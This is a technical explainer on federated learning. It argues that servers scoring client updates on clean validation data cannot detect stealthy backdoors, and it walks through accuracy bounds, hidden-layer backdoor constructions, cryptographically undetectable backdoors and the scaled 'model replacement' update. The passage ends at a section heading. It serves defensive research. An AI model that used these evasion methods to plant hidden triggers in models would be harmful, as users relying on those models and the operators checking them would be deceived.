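# Why stealthy federated backdoors pass validation-based update scoring

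## How a server scores client updates on validation data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones and tasks such as predicting the next word on a keyboard.

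The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check directly that a participant trained as told. But if it holds a small set of clean, labelled examples, it can run each returned model on them and discard any that makes the predictions worse. This is a sensible defence against participants who want to ruin the model, but a much weaker one against a *backdoor*, a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that does not affect ordinary predictions.

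### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of participants, the *clients*, and sends them the current *global model*, whose parameters form a long vector $G_t$. Client $i$ runs gradient descent over its own $n_i$ examples, usually for a few passes, and ends with a changed model $L_i$. The difference $u_i = L_i - G_t$ is its *update*. The server then averages, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

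$$G_{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{n} L_i = G_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{n} u_i, \qquad n = \sum_{i \in S_t} n_i .$$

Work on backdoors often drops these weights and counts every client equally. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, give the reason: a malicious client could otherwise claim an enormous dataset and buy itself influence. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, also use equal weights and add a server-side step size $\eta$, so that with $N$ clients in total

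$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i \in S_t} u_i .$$

In their image-classification experiment, $N$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 1, so the server adds an update to the global model at one hundredth of its size. A client's submission is therefore quite different from its effect on the global model, and a server can score either.

Client data are also *non-IID*, meaning that different clients draw their examples from different distributions. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that models trained on such small, unusual datasets overfit, drift away from the global model and often have low accuracy, and that averaging corrects much of this. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging helped even without skewed data. They trained two digit classifiers from the same starting point on separate samples of 600 images, and the average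 of the two had a much lower loss on the full training set than either classifier alone. An honest client's model can therefore score poorly on its own. The range of scores among clients that follow the rules, the *honest spread*, limits how strict any test can be.

In experiments, researchers usually create the skew by dividing a dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower value of the parameter $\alpha$ makes the shares more uneven. Dao and colleagues found that different papers used values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which makes it hard to compare defences across papers.

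### Backdoors, triggers and the attacker's powers

A backdoor makes a model give an output the attacker chose on a set of inputs the attacker chose. The *trigger* is whatever marks an input as part of that set. A patch trigger is a small fixed pattern of pixels that the attacker pastes onto an image. Dao and colleagues use a 5 × 5 pixel square on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model then classifies any image with the patch as, for instance, "bird".

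A semantic trigger works without any tampering with the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image models to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a vertically striped wall. They also trained a word-prediction model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The person who types that phrase doesn't need any connection to the attacker.

Two numbers describe a backdoored model $G$:

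$$\text{main-task accuracy} = \Pr\big[G(x) = y\big] \ \text{ for ordinary inputs } x \text{ with true label } y,$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[G(x) = \text{the attacker's output}\big] \ \text{ for triggered inputs } x.$$

Some papers call the attack success rate "backdoor accuracy". Measuring it requires inputs that contain the trigger, and researchers have these because they built the attack. To test the green-car backdoor and the two other car backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held three trigger images out of the attacker's training and used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. A server that does not know the trigger has no such test set, so it can estimate only main-task accuracy from its validation data.

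The usual threat model gives the attacker one client or a small share of them, for example phones infected with malware. On those devices the attacker controls the data, the training procedure, the finished weights, and how all of these change from round to round. The attacker does not control the averaging rule or honest clients. Papers differ on what the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which detection method the server runs, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on its own secrecy, whereas Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the server's aggregation algorithm. This assumption matters for validation scoring because an attacker who knows the test can train an update to pass it.

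### From a validation set to a decision

When a round's updates arrive, the server adds each client's update to a separate copy of the global model, runs the result on the validation examples, and records the accuracy or the loss (a number that rises as the model puts less probability on the right answers). It then compares the scores with a cut-off or with each other, drops the updates that score badly, and averages the rest.

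Under that description, the server scores the *submitted model*, $G_t + u_i$, as the client left it. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) builds an aggregation rule on this score. The server sorts the submitted models by loss on its trusted data, starts from the best one, and averages in the next-best models one at a time, stopping at the first that fails to lower the loss of the running average.

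The server will not deploy a submitted model alone, however, so it may prefer to score what the client does to the average. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) proposes computing the new global model twice, once with client $i$ (call it $A_i$) and once without it ($B_i$), and taking the difference in validation error $E$:

$$\text{impact}_i = E(A_i) - E(B_i).$$

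A variant uses loss instead of error rate. In both cases, the server removes the $c$ clients with the largest impact, where $c$ is an upper bound on the number of malicious clients that the server must know beforehand. The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 handwritten digits. The attack raised the error of the trimmed mean, a robust averaging rule that discards extreme values in each coordinate, from 0.12 to 0.23. Rejection by error rate lowered it only to 0.21, while rejection by loss brought it back to 0.12. Loss may have worked better partly because it registers smaller shifts. An error rate over 100 examples moves in steps of one percentage point, and a single client's effect on an average is often smaller than that.

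The server can also score only the finished global model $G_{t+1}$ and return to an earlier version if the error jumps. The same paper considers a rollback of this kind, using training error, and rejects it because an attack in every round caused no jump. The error still fell until training converged, but to a worse level. A bad score for the global model also doesn't show which client caused it.

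### Thresholds and the Zeno score

The plainest decision rule is a threshold on the submitted model. With a tolerance $\tau \ge 0$, the server accepts update $u_i$ if

$$\text{Acc}(G_t + u_i) \ge \text{Acc}(G_t) - \tau \qquad \text{or, using loss,} \qquad \ell(G_t + u_i) \le \ell(G_t) + \tau .$$

If $\tau$ is narrower than the spread of honest clients' scores, the server rejects clients whose data are merely unusual, and learning from such clients is a large part of why people use federated learning. In the 2019 tests, adding error-rate rejection to a median-based averaging rule under attack raised the error from 0.19 to 0.25, and the paper attributes increases of this sort to the removal of honest models. If $\tau$ is wide enough to keep these clients, a malicious update with a score in the same range also passes.

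Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, rank the updates and take their size into account. Restated for an update $u$ that the server adds to the global model, their score is

$$\text{Score}(u) = \ell(G_t) - \ell(G_t + u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2 ,$$

that is, the fall in validation loss minus a penalty on the squared length of the update, with $\rho$ setting how heavily size counts. (The original works with gradients and a learning rate, which only rescales $\rho$.) Suppose the global model's loss is 0.50 and $\rho$ is 0.001. An update of squared length 10 that lowers the loss to 0.46 scores 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Another lowers it further, to 0.45, but has squared length 40 and scores only 0.01. The penalty reflects the idea that a small change does little damage even when it is wrong, and it bears on attackers who enlarge their updates to survive averaging.

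The server averages the $m - b$ highest-scoring updates out of $m$, where $b$ must be at least the number of faulty ones. It draws new validation examples each round, after the updates have arrived, so that nobody can fit an update to them. Xie and colleagues used four examples per round in most of their experiments and report that one still works. *Zeno++* (2019), a version for clients that report at different times, replaces the ranking with a fixed cut-off on a score of the same form.

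All of these rules were developed for a different threat than backdoors. The literature calls a client that may send anything *Byzantine*, but the tests mostly use clients that damage the model as a whole. Xie and colleagues ran 20 workers, of which up to 12 were faulty and either trained on wrong labels or sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The 2019 study of local model poisoning is explicitly limited to attacks that raise the error indiscriminately. Six years later, FedGreed was tested against wrong labels and random noise, with up to 80% of clients malicious.

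Both Zeno and FedGreed come with an argument that any malicious update they accept is tolerable, because it must have scored at least as well as some honest update and so cannot do much harm. The argument is sound for harm that consists of loss on ordinary data, but a backdoor does its harm on the inputs the attacker targets. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) defines a model-poisoning adversary as a client whose update performs essentially as well on the public validation set as an honest one. To catch such updates, it relies on two further checks, a range test and a cosine-similarity test, which together rejected 481 of 500 in its simulation.

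Scoring updates this way requires the server to hold clean data, which Dao and colleagues argue contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. Their benchmark gives the server none. The objection is somewhat weaker for Zeno, which needs very little data. A server could also use public data, but that may be a poor sample of the task. McMahan and colleagues chose phones as their setting because chat messages differ from Wikipedia and people's own snapshots differ from Flickr photos.

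### When the server cannot see the updates

Per-client scoring also requires the server to see each client's update, which many federated systems prevent because updates leak information about the training data. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple text model, the non-zero entries of a gradient can reveal exactly which words a user typed. *Secure aggregation* hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum, so the server obtains only the sum. Secret sharing lets the server finish the calculation when some clients drop out.

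Under secure aggregation, the server cannot compute $G_t + u_i$ for any single client or recompute the average without that client. It can still score the finished global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say secure aggregation helps the attacker because the server can no longer trace an anomaly to its source.

Cryptographers have tried to restore some checking without exposing the updates. In one approach, the client uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that a statement about its update is true without revealing anything else. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists the typical statements: the update's length is within a given bound, or the client executed a training step correctly. A client that runs the prescribed training step on poisoned data could presumably prove both.

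Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, get further by using several servers, at least one of which must be honest. Clients encrypt their updates under a joint key, and decryption requires all the servers to cooperate. The servers also jointly generate a random factor that no single party knows, and each client multiplies its update by the encrypted factor before uploading it. The servers then compute distances, lengths and inner products on these masked, encrypted updates and decrypt only the results. The factor hides the values but keeps their order, which is enough to pick out the update closest to its neighbours or to discard extremes. Under one of the supported rules, FLTrust, the server also uses clean data: it trains a reference update on its own trusted examples and weights each client's update by the angle between it and the reference. The protocol does not run a validation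 set through a deep network with encrypted weights, which would take far more computation. Kasyap and colleagues report that accuracy hardly drops when 40% of clients attack, including with backdoors. But a successful backdoor also leaves accuracy intact, so this result does not show whether the backdoors worked.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) guards against a dishonest server but does not hide the updates from it. The server receives every update in plain form, excludes those that point away from the average of all the updates, and publishes a proof that it applied this rule and averaged the rest correctly. It could also score the submitted models on validation data, but proving that it had done so honestly would be hard. Comparisons, sorting and floating-point arithmetic all take a lot of computation inside a proof,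 and a pass through a neural network involves many operations. The paper mentions an earlier system, BVDFed, that filters by loss and verifies the resulting aggregate but, according to the paper, does not verify the filtering decisions themselves.

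## The argument that clean validation data cannot reveal a backdoor

A validation score depends only on the outputs that a model gives on the validation examples. If a backdoor changes none of those outputs, it cannot change the score, whatever it does on other inputs. The argument has three premises:

1. The server computes its score from the submitted model's outputs on the validation examples alone.
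2. The backdoored model gives the same outputs as a clean counterpart everywhere except on a set of inputs $R$, the trigger region.
3. An input from the distribution that supplies the validation examples falls in $R$ with only a small probability $p$.

The backdoored model therefore very probably gets exactly the same score as its clean counterpart, which is the model the same client would have returned after training on the same ordinary data without the backdoor. No cut-off can accept one and reject the other when their scores are the same. The server never has the clean counterpart to compare against.

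The argument predates its use in federated learning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but this check misses odd behaviour on very rare applications. The company could train the classifier so that a tiny change in the requested amount gets any loan approved, and then sell the trick to applicants. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter that handles ordinary mail correctly but lets through any message with an invisible mark.

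### How far accuracy can move

Write $M$ for the clean counterpart and $\tilde M$ for the backdoored model. On a given input, one can be right and the other wrong only if their outputs differ, which happens only inside $R$. Therefore

$$\big|\text{Acc}(\tilde M) - \text{Acc}(M)\big| \;\le\; \Pr\big[\tilde M(x) \ne M(x)\big] \;\le\; \Pr[x \in R] \;=\; p .$$

This holds for any type of model, even if the backdoor works on every input in $R$. For a patch trigger, $p$ is practically zero, because unmodified photographs do not contain the patch.

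That bound applies to accuracy over the whole distribution, but a server has only a sample. If it draws $m$ validation examples independently, the chance that none of them lies in $R$ is $(1-p)^m$, or roughly $e^{-pm}$. With $p$ = 1/10,000 and 1,000 examples, that chance is about 90%. In the remaining 10% of cases, usually only one example lies in $R$, and one extra error lowers measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

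A larger validation set makes hits more likely, but each hit then has a smaller effect on accuracy. For a 95% chance of at least one hit at this value of $p$, the server needs about 30,000 examples, and one error among 30,000 changes accuracy by only 0.003 percentage points. Whatever the size of the set, the expected change is at most $p$, here 0.01 percentage points.

Ordinary sampling error is not the main thing hiding the backdoor. It is true that a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score anywhere from 88% to 92% on 1,000 random examples, a range that would swamp a shift of 0.1 points. But the server scores $G_t$ and $G_t + u_i$ on the *same* examples, so most of the luck of the draw cancels. Only examples on which the two models disagree contribute to the difference:

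$$\text{Acc}(G_t + u_i) - \text{Acc}(G_t) = \frac{\text{errors corrected} - \text{errors introduced}}{m}.$$

If an update only installed a backdoor, a single wrong answer caused by it would stand out, because accuracy would change by −0.1 points instead of zero. But honest updates also change many answers. For example, one honest client's update might correct 12 of the 1,000 answers and spoil 8, a change of +0.4 points, while another's might correct 7 and spoil 13, a change of −0.6. A malicious client that also trains on ordinary data will get a change somewhere in this range, and a further −0.1 makes no visible difference. This variation among honest updates is the main reason the backdoor stays hidden, and collecting more validation data does not remove it, because the clients' models really do differ in accuracy.

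### The same argument for loss

A validation example that triggers the backdoor can affect average loss much more than accuracy, so a server that uses loss gets a clearer signal from it. If the backdoored model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the loss on that example is about 13.8, and one such example among 1,000 raises the average by about 0.014. If no validation example triggers the backdoor and the model's outputs otherwise match the clean model's, neither loss nor accuracy changes.

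In a real network the outputs will not be quite identical, because the weights that the attacker changes also take part in ordinary predictions. A Taylor expansion shows how much this matters. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the clean counterpart and $v$ the extra change that installs the backdoor. Then the validation loss is

$$\ell(\theta + v) = \ell(\theta) + g^\top v + \tfrac12\, v^\top H v + \dots,$$

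where $g$ is the gradient of the validation loss at $\theta$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Late in training $g$ is small, since many rounds of honest updates have already used up the easy improvements. That leaves the curvature term, which is small if $v$ points in a direction in which the loss surface is nearly flat.

Large networks have many such directions. When a model fits its validation examples well, $H$ is close to a sum of one contribution per example, and in a ten-class problem each contribution involves at most nine independent directions. A thousand examples therefore account for at most 9,000 directions, and the gradient is a combination of these same directions. The image model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked has 2.7 million parameters, so in more than 99% of its dimensions a small change barely affects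 the validation loss, to second order. This leaves many dimensions in which a backdoor could lie, but it doesn't prove that a useful one exists there, and the expansion is reliable only when $v$ is small.

### A linear classifier with an unused feature

A classifier with three input features shows the extreme case. It computes a score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$ and predicts the class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose the third feature is zero in every validation example and the global model has weights (2, −1, 0). An attacker submits the update (0, 0, −5). The results below use logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y \cdot \text{score}})$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1.

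| Input | True label | Score before | Score after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 2, 0) | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | +1 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.20 | 3.53 |

The last row is the first input with the trigger switched on. The first two rows represent any possible validation example, and nothing in them changes. Every derivative of the validation loss with respect to $w_3$ contains a factor of $x_3$, which is always zero in validation data, so these terms of the expansion vanish at every order. Zeno's size penalty would subtract $25\rho$ from this update's score, but it would subtract the same amount from an honest update of the same length.

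Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for an attacker with less power, who can only add mislabelled examples to a training set. Ordinary inputs occupy an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, with $s < d$. The attacker shifts some examples by a fixed vector perpendicular to that subspace and labels them with the target class. A learner that picks any linear classifier with no training errors will, with high probability, get one that is accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on shifted ones. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the desired success rate and the complexity of the model class but does not grow with the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can be vanishingly small. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, and the classes are separated by a margin, a random direction works as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to know the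 subspace.

The result also covers classifiers built on arbitrary functions of the input, provided that at least one of these functions is zero on all ordinary data and the trigger makes it non-zero. A federated attacker has an easier task than the attacker in this theorem because a client can set the weight directly.

### A weight change inside one layer

Neural networks seldom have an input that is always zero, but their hidden layers can be exploited in a similar way. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) show in *Attack of the Tails* how to build a backdoor by changing the weights of a single layer. Their triggers are *edge-case* inputs, natural inputs so rare that training and test sets hardly contain them. They assume that the network already has *adversarial examples*, meaning that each edge-case input $x_j$ has a slightly altered version, within distance $\varepsilon$, that the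 network gives the attacker's label. Their construction converts these input changes into one change to the weights, so that the network also gives the unaltered edge-case inputs that label.

Let $a_j$ be the vector of activations that enters the chosen layer when the network processes $x_j$, and let $a_j + e_j$ be the vector for the altered version. Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix and $W + \Delta$ the attacker's replacement. The change $\Delta$ must satisfy

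$$\Delta a_j = 0 \ \text{ for every clean input}, \qquad \Delta a_j = W e_j \ \text{ for every edge-case input}.$$

The first condition keeps the layer's output on clean inputs the same. No other layer changes, so the network's final output on these inputs also stays the same. The second condition changes the layer's output on an edge-case input to $W a_j + W e_j$, which is exactly what the original layer produced for the adversarial version of that input. The remaining layers then misclassify the edge-case input as they did the adversarial version.

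To solve for $\Delta$, stack the activation vectors of all $n$ inputs, clean and edge-case, as the rows of a matrix $A$. Let $E$ be the matrix whose columns are $e_j$ for edge-case inputs and zero for clean ones. The conditions become $\Delta A^\top = W E$. If $A A^\top$ is invertible, the smallest solution is

$$\Delta = W E\, (A A^\top)^{-1} A, \qquad \lVert \Delta \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{k}}{\rho_A},$$

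where $k$ is the number of edge-case inputs and $\rho_A$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. The bound also uses two assumptions about the network: no layer's weight matrix has norm above 1, and the activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Together these ensure that a perturbation does not grow on its way through the layers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That conclusion depends on the invertibility condition, which is very demanding. $A A^\top$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, and it is invertible only if the $n$ rows of $A$ are linearly independent. Since $A$ has one column for each number entering the layer, the layer must be at least as wide as the number of data points. The fully connected layers of the network that Wang and colleagues attack on CIFAR-10 take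 512 inputs. The dataset has 50,000 training images, and the attack adds 784 edge-case images, so $A$ would have 50,784 rows and 512 columns. Its rows cannot be independent. (The theorem does not cover the network's convolutional layers.)

A NeurIPS referee for *Attack of the Tails* (2020) raised the related doubt that activations in real networks are usually highly correlated and of low rank, which would make the upper bound vacuous. This is a valid objection to the theorem, but low rank among the *clean* activations helps the attacker. The equations for clean inputs only require $\Delta$ to be zero on the space those activations span. If this space has dimension $r$ in a layer of width $d$, the other $d - r$ dimensions are free, like the unused feature in the linear classifier. The attacker can then satisfy the equations for up to $d - r$ edge-case inputs, provided that the parts of their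 activations outside the clean space are linearly independent. For instance, if the activations of 50,000 clean images spanned only 200 of 512 dimensions, the attacker could fit up to 312 edge-case images.

Real activations rarely lie exactly in a subspace. They usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so $\Delta$ has small effects on clean inputs rather than none. The size of $\Delta$ can also be a problem. With 784 edge-case images, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and a smallest singular value of 0.1, the bound on $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is 28, while the network's layers are assumed to have norm at most 1. A bound that large is little help in judging whether the backdoor would pass a limit on update length.

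Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Take any edge-case input $i$ and any clean input $j$. Subtracting the two conditions gives $\Delta(a_i - a_j) = W e_i$, so

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert W e_i \rVert}{\lVert a_i - a_j \rVert}.$$

If the network represents the two inputs almost identically, only a very large weight change can make it produce different outputs for them. Backdoors built this way therefore require the smallest weight changes on inputs that the network represents very differently from ordinary ones, and these are also the inputs least likely to appear in a validation set.

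### Hardness results and what they leave open

So far the server has drawn its test inputs at random. It could instead search for inputs on which a model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues state two propositions about such searches.

Their Proposition 1 states that deciding whether a ReLU network $f$ equals a given function $g$ everywhere on the cube $[0,1]^n$ is NP-hard. An efficient method that always gave the right answer would make every problem in the class NP efficiently solvable, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. A pair of ReLU units represents each variable and its negation, and a small group of units computes a number between 0 and 1 for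 each clause. The final unit is positive only if the clause values add up to more than the number of clauses minus one. The function $g$ is set to zero everywhere, so the network differs from $g$ somewhere in the cube exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

This is a strong result about backdoors, but it is rather far from practice. It assumes the defender has the true labelling function $g$, which no server has. It also treats any difference from $g$ as a backdoor, so an honestly trained model with a single ordinary error would count as backdoored.

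Proposition 2 is meant to show that a backdoor can lie in a region so small that gradient-based searches will miss it. The preprint defines two one-neuron networks on inputs distributed uniformly over the cube. Writing $\bar x$ for the average of the $n$ coordinates,

$$f(x) = \max(\bar x - 1,\, 0), \qquad g(x) = \max(\bar x - \tfrac12,\, 0).$$

The first is zero on the whole cube, while the second is positive wherever $\bar x$ exceeds 1/2. Wang and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality to claim that this region has probability at most $e^{-n/2}$. The threshold cannot be right, because each coordinate is distributed symmetrically about 1/2, so the average exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by a margin $t$ at $e^{-2nt^2}$, and with a threshold of 1/2 the margin is zero.

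Raising the threshold from 1/2 to 3/4 repairs the proposition. The region then has probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072 and the bound is about $10^{-167}$. The two networks still differ by 1/4 at the corner where every coordinate is 1. The printed bound of $e^{-n/2}$ would need a margin of 1/2 and hence a threshold of 1, at which the networks would no longer differ.

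Even the repaired result applies only to a special case. Both networks are constant outside the region, so their gradients there are zero and a search that starts at a random point has no direction to follow. A trained image classifier, however, has non-zero gradients almost everywhere, and photographs are nothing like uniform noise. Two of the NeurIPS referees raised these points. One asked how strong the assumption of a uniform distribution was, and the other asked whether the edge-case sets in the experiments had anything like exponentially small probability.

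Goldwasser and colleagues prove much stronger results using cryptography. They call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Their first construction uses digital signatures. The classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another as a possible signature, and checks the signature alongside its normal computation. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output. Anyone can verify a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

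Consequently, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. This result is stronger than the bound with $p$ because it covers inputs the server chooses deliberately as well as inputs it draws at random. Without the attacker's help, a server could not feasibly assemble a validation set that contains a trigger.

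However, this guarantee is about finding triggers, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network's weights. They show that certain signature schemes fit into a network only four layers deep, which could run alongside the original. But in federated learning the server normally fixes the architecture, so a client would have to build the check into existing layers, and the check would then have to survive averaging with other clients' weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a network can be rebuilt with one more layer so that gradient descent never changes it, but this too requires a new architecture, and the theorem does not cover averaging.

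Their second type of construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. It applies only to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, random Fourier features, whose hidden units compute cosines, and random ReLU networks. In both, training adjusts only the output layer, and the hidden weights keep their initial random values. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but conceals a secret direction, and adding this direction to an input flips the classification. Telling this distribution apart from the genuine one would require solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe to be hard. Because the attacker runs the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the randomness, a proof that a client trained correctly would not rule out the backdoor unless it also certified the random numbers.

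This second threat does not carry over easily to federated averaging, where the server supplies the starting weights and training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. Another weakness is that anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the secret direction and use it on any other input.

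*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison labels gets no such protection. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples, triggered and ordinary, as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko tried two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at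 chance.

This limits the hardness results but does not show that the validation score can detect a backdoor. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has labelled trigger examples, which a server with only clean data lacks. The proof also excludes attackers who write weights directly, as a malicious federated client can.

The hardness results are about worst cases, but a detector only has to deal with the backdoors that attackers actually plant. If P and NP differ, as most believe, NP-hardness means that no efficient method handles every network correctly. A method could still catch nearly all backdoors made by ordinary training, with occasional mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors planted through poisoned data probably do not meet their strictest definition, since existing methods find statistical traces of the poisoned examples in a network's internal representations.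 Manoj and Blum also give conditions under which a learner that knows the possible triggers can detect poisoning by training against all of them at once, because sufficiently poisoned data make it impossible to reach a low error. That method needs the training data, which a federated server never receives. The probability argument is also limited, because it covers only a model's outputs on clean inputs, not its weights, its hidden activations or its outputs on other inputs.

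### When the argument fails

The argument fails when a backdoor also changes the model's predictions on clean inputs. This happened when Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to label any image with a certain pixel pattern as a bird. When the attacker's training set contained too little ordinary data, the model overfitted and classified most images as birds, with or without the pattern. The attack needed 20,000 benign images to avoid this, compared with 640 for the backdoors based on a car's colour, stripes or background. Birds make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a model that classifies everything as a bird is only 10% accurate, and even a very lenient threshold would reject it.

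The argument can also fail because the model has little spare capacity. Manoj and Blum measure this by memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability one. They prove that if this number is zero for the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce, no backdoor of their kind exists. For example, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has zero capacity when the data fill a convex region around the origin, because tilting the boundary by any angle puts some ordinary inputs on the wrong side. If the data fill only $s$ dimensions of a $d$-dimensional space, the capacity is at least $d - s$. Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that lose no accuracy, and a real attacker can accept a small loss as long as it stays within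 the spread among honest updates. Models with little capacity also tend to be worse at their main task, as Wang and colleagues found when they attacked networks of different sizes.

*Heavy scaling* exposes some backdoors too. In the image experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker multiplies its update by 100 so that the backdoor survives averaging. The flatness argument applies only to small changes. Multiplying an update by 100 multiplies the first-order term of the loss expansion by 100 and the curvature term by 10,000. A backdoor that would have raised the loss by 0.0001 through curvature would now raise it by 1, if the expansion still held at that distance. A server that scores the submitted model is therefore much more likely to detect the backdoor than one that scores the new global model, in which averaging has undone the scaling. The linear classifier with an unused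 feature is one exception, because its update could be a thousand times larger without affecting any clean input.

Finally, the validation set may contain *trigger-like inputs*. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, which would be 0.06% of the images if all 30 are among the 50,000 used for training. A random validation set of 1,000 images would then include at least one green car about 45% of the time. With 10,000 images, the server could expect six green cars, but six errors would lower accuracy by only 0.06 points, as the bound with $p$ implies. The score is informative only if the server includes triggered inputs far more often than they occur naturally. If 100 of 1,000 validation images were green cars, a fully successful backdoor could lower accuracy by up to 10 points. But to assemble such a set, the server would need some idea of the trigger, and for a backdoor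 based on digital signatures it would need the attacker's secret key.

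## Model replacement and accuracy checks on each update

A backdoor that works perfectly in a lone attacker's model almost disappears after averaging, because the server shrinks each client's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counter this with *model replacement*, which enlarges the malicious update beforehand by the same factor. The averaged global model is then about as accurate as before and gets a normal validation score. The enlarged update may score very badly on its own, however, which gives a server that scores each submission some chance of catching the attack. Papers often don't distinguish these two results when they claim that a backdoor "preserves main-task accuracy".

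### How a scaled update survives averaging

Let $X$ be the model that the attacker wants everyone to receive, which is accurate on ordinary inputs but contains the backdoor. Putting $X$ in place of $G_{t+1}$ in the equal-weight averaging rule, with its step size $\eta$ and $N$ clients in total, and solving for the attacker's own update $u_m$ gives

$$u_m = \frac{N}{\eta}\,(X - G_t) - \sum_{i \ne m} u_i .$$

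The attacker does not know the last term, because it consists of the other clients' updates from the same round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simply drop it. They argue that once the global model is close to convergence, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and cancel out in the sum. The attacker therefore sends only $\frac{N}{\eta}(X - G_t)$, and the server ends up with

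$$G_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i \ne m} u_i .$$

The attacker's model has taken the place of the old global model, and the honest clients' usual step comes on top.

For example, suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.52 in $X$, and that $N/\eta$ is 100. The attacker multiplies the difference of 0.02 by 100 and sends an update of 2.00. The server divides this by 100 and adds it to 0.50, which gives 0.52 apart from the honest clients' contribution. In the submitted model, however, the same weight is 2.50.

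The attack relies more on honest updates cancelling out when the step size $\eta$ is larger. On the image task, nine honest clients each contribute one hundredth of their update, so little remains even if nothing cancels. On the word-prediction task, $\eta$ is 800 and each round has 99 honest clients, so their average update is applied at about 95% of its full size. Early in training, these updates are large and point in similar directions, so they overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors from the first rounds faded quickly, whereas those planted after about round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last.

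A scaling factor below $N/\eta$ moves the global model only part of the way to $X$, but on the word task this was often enough for high backdoor accuracy. Factors well above $N/\eta$ did not ruin the global model's accuracy.

### Results on images and on Reddit comments

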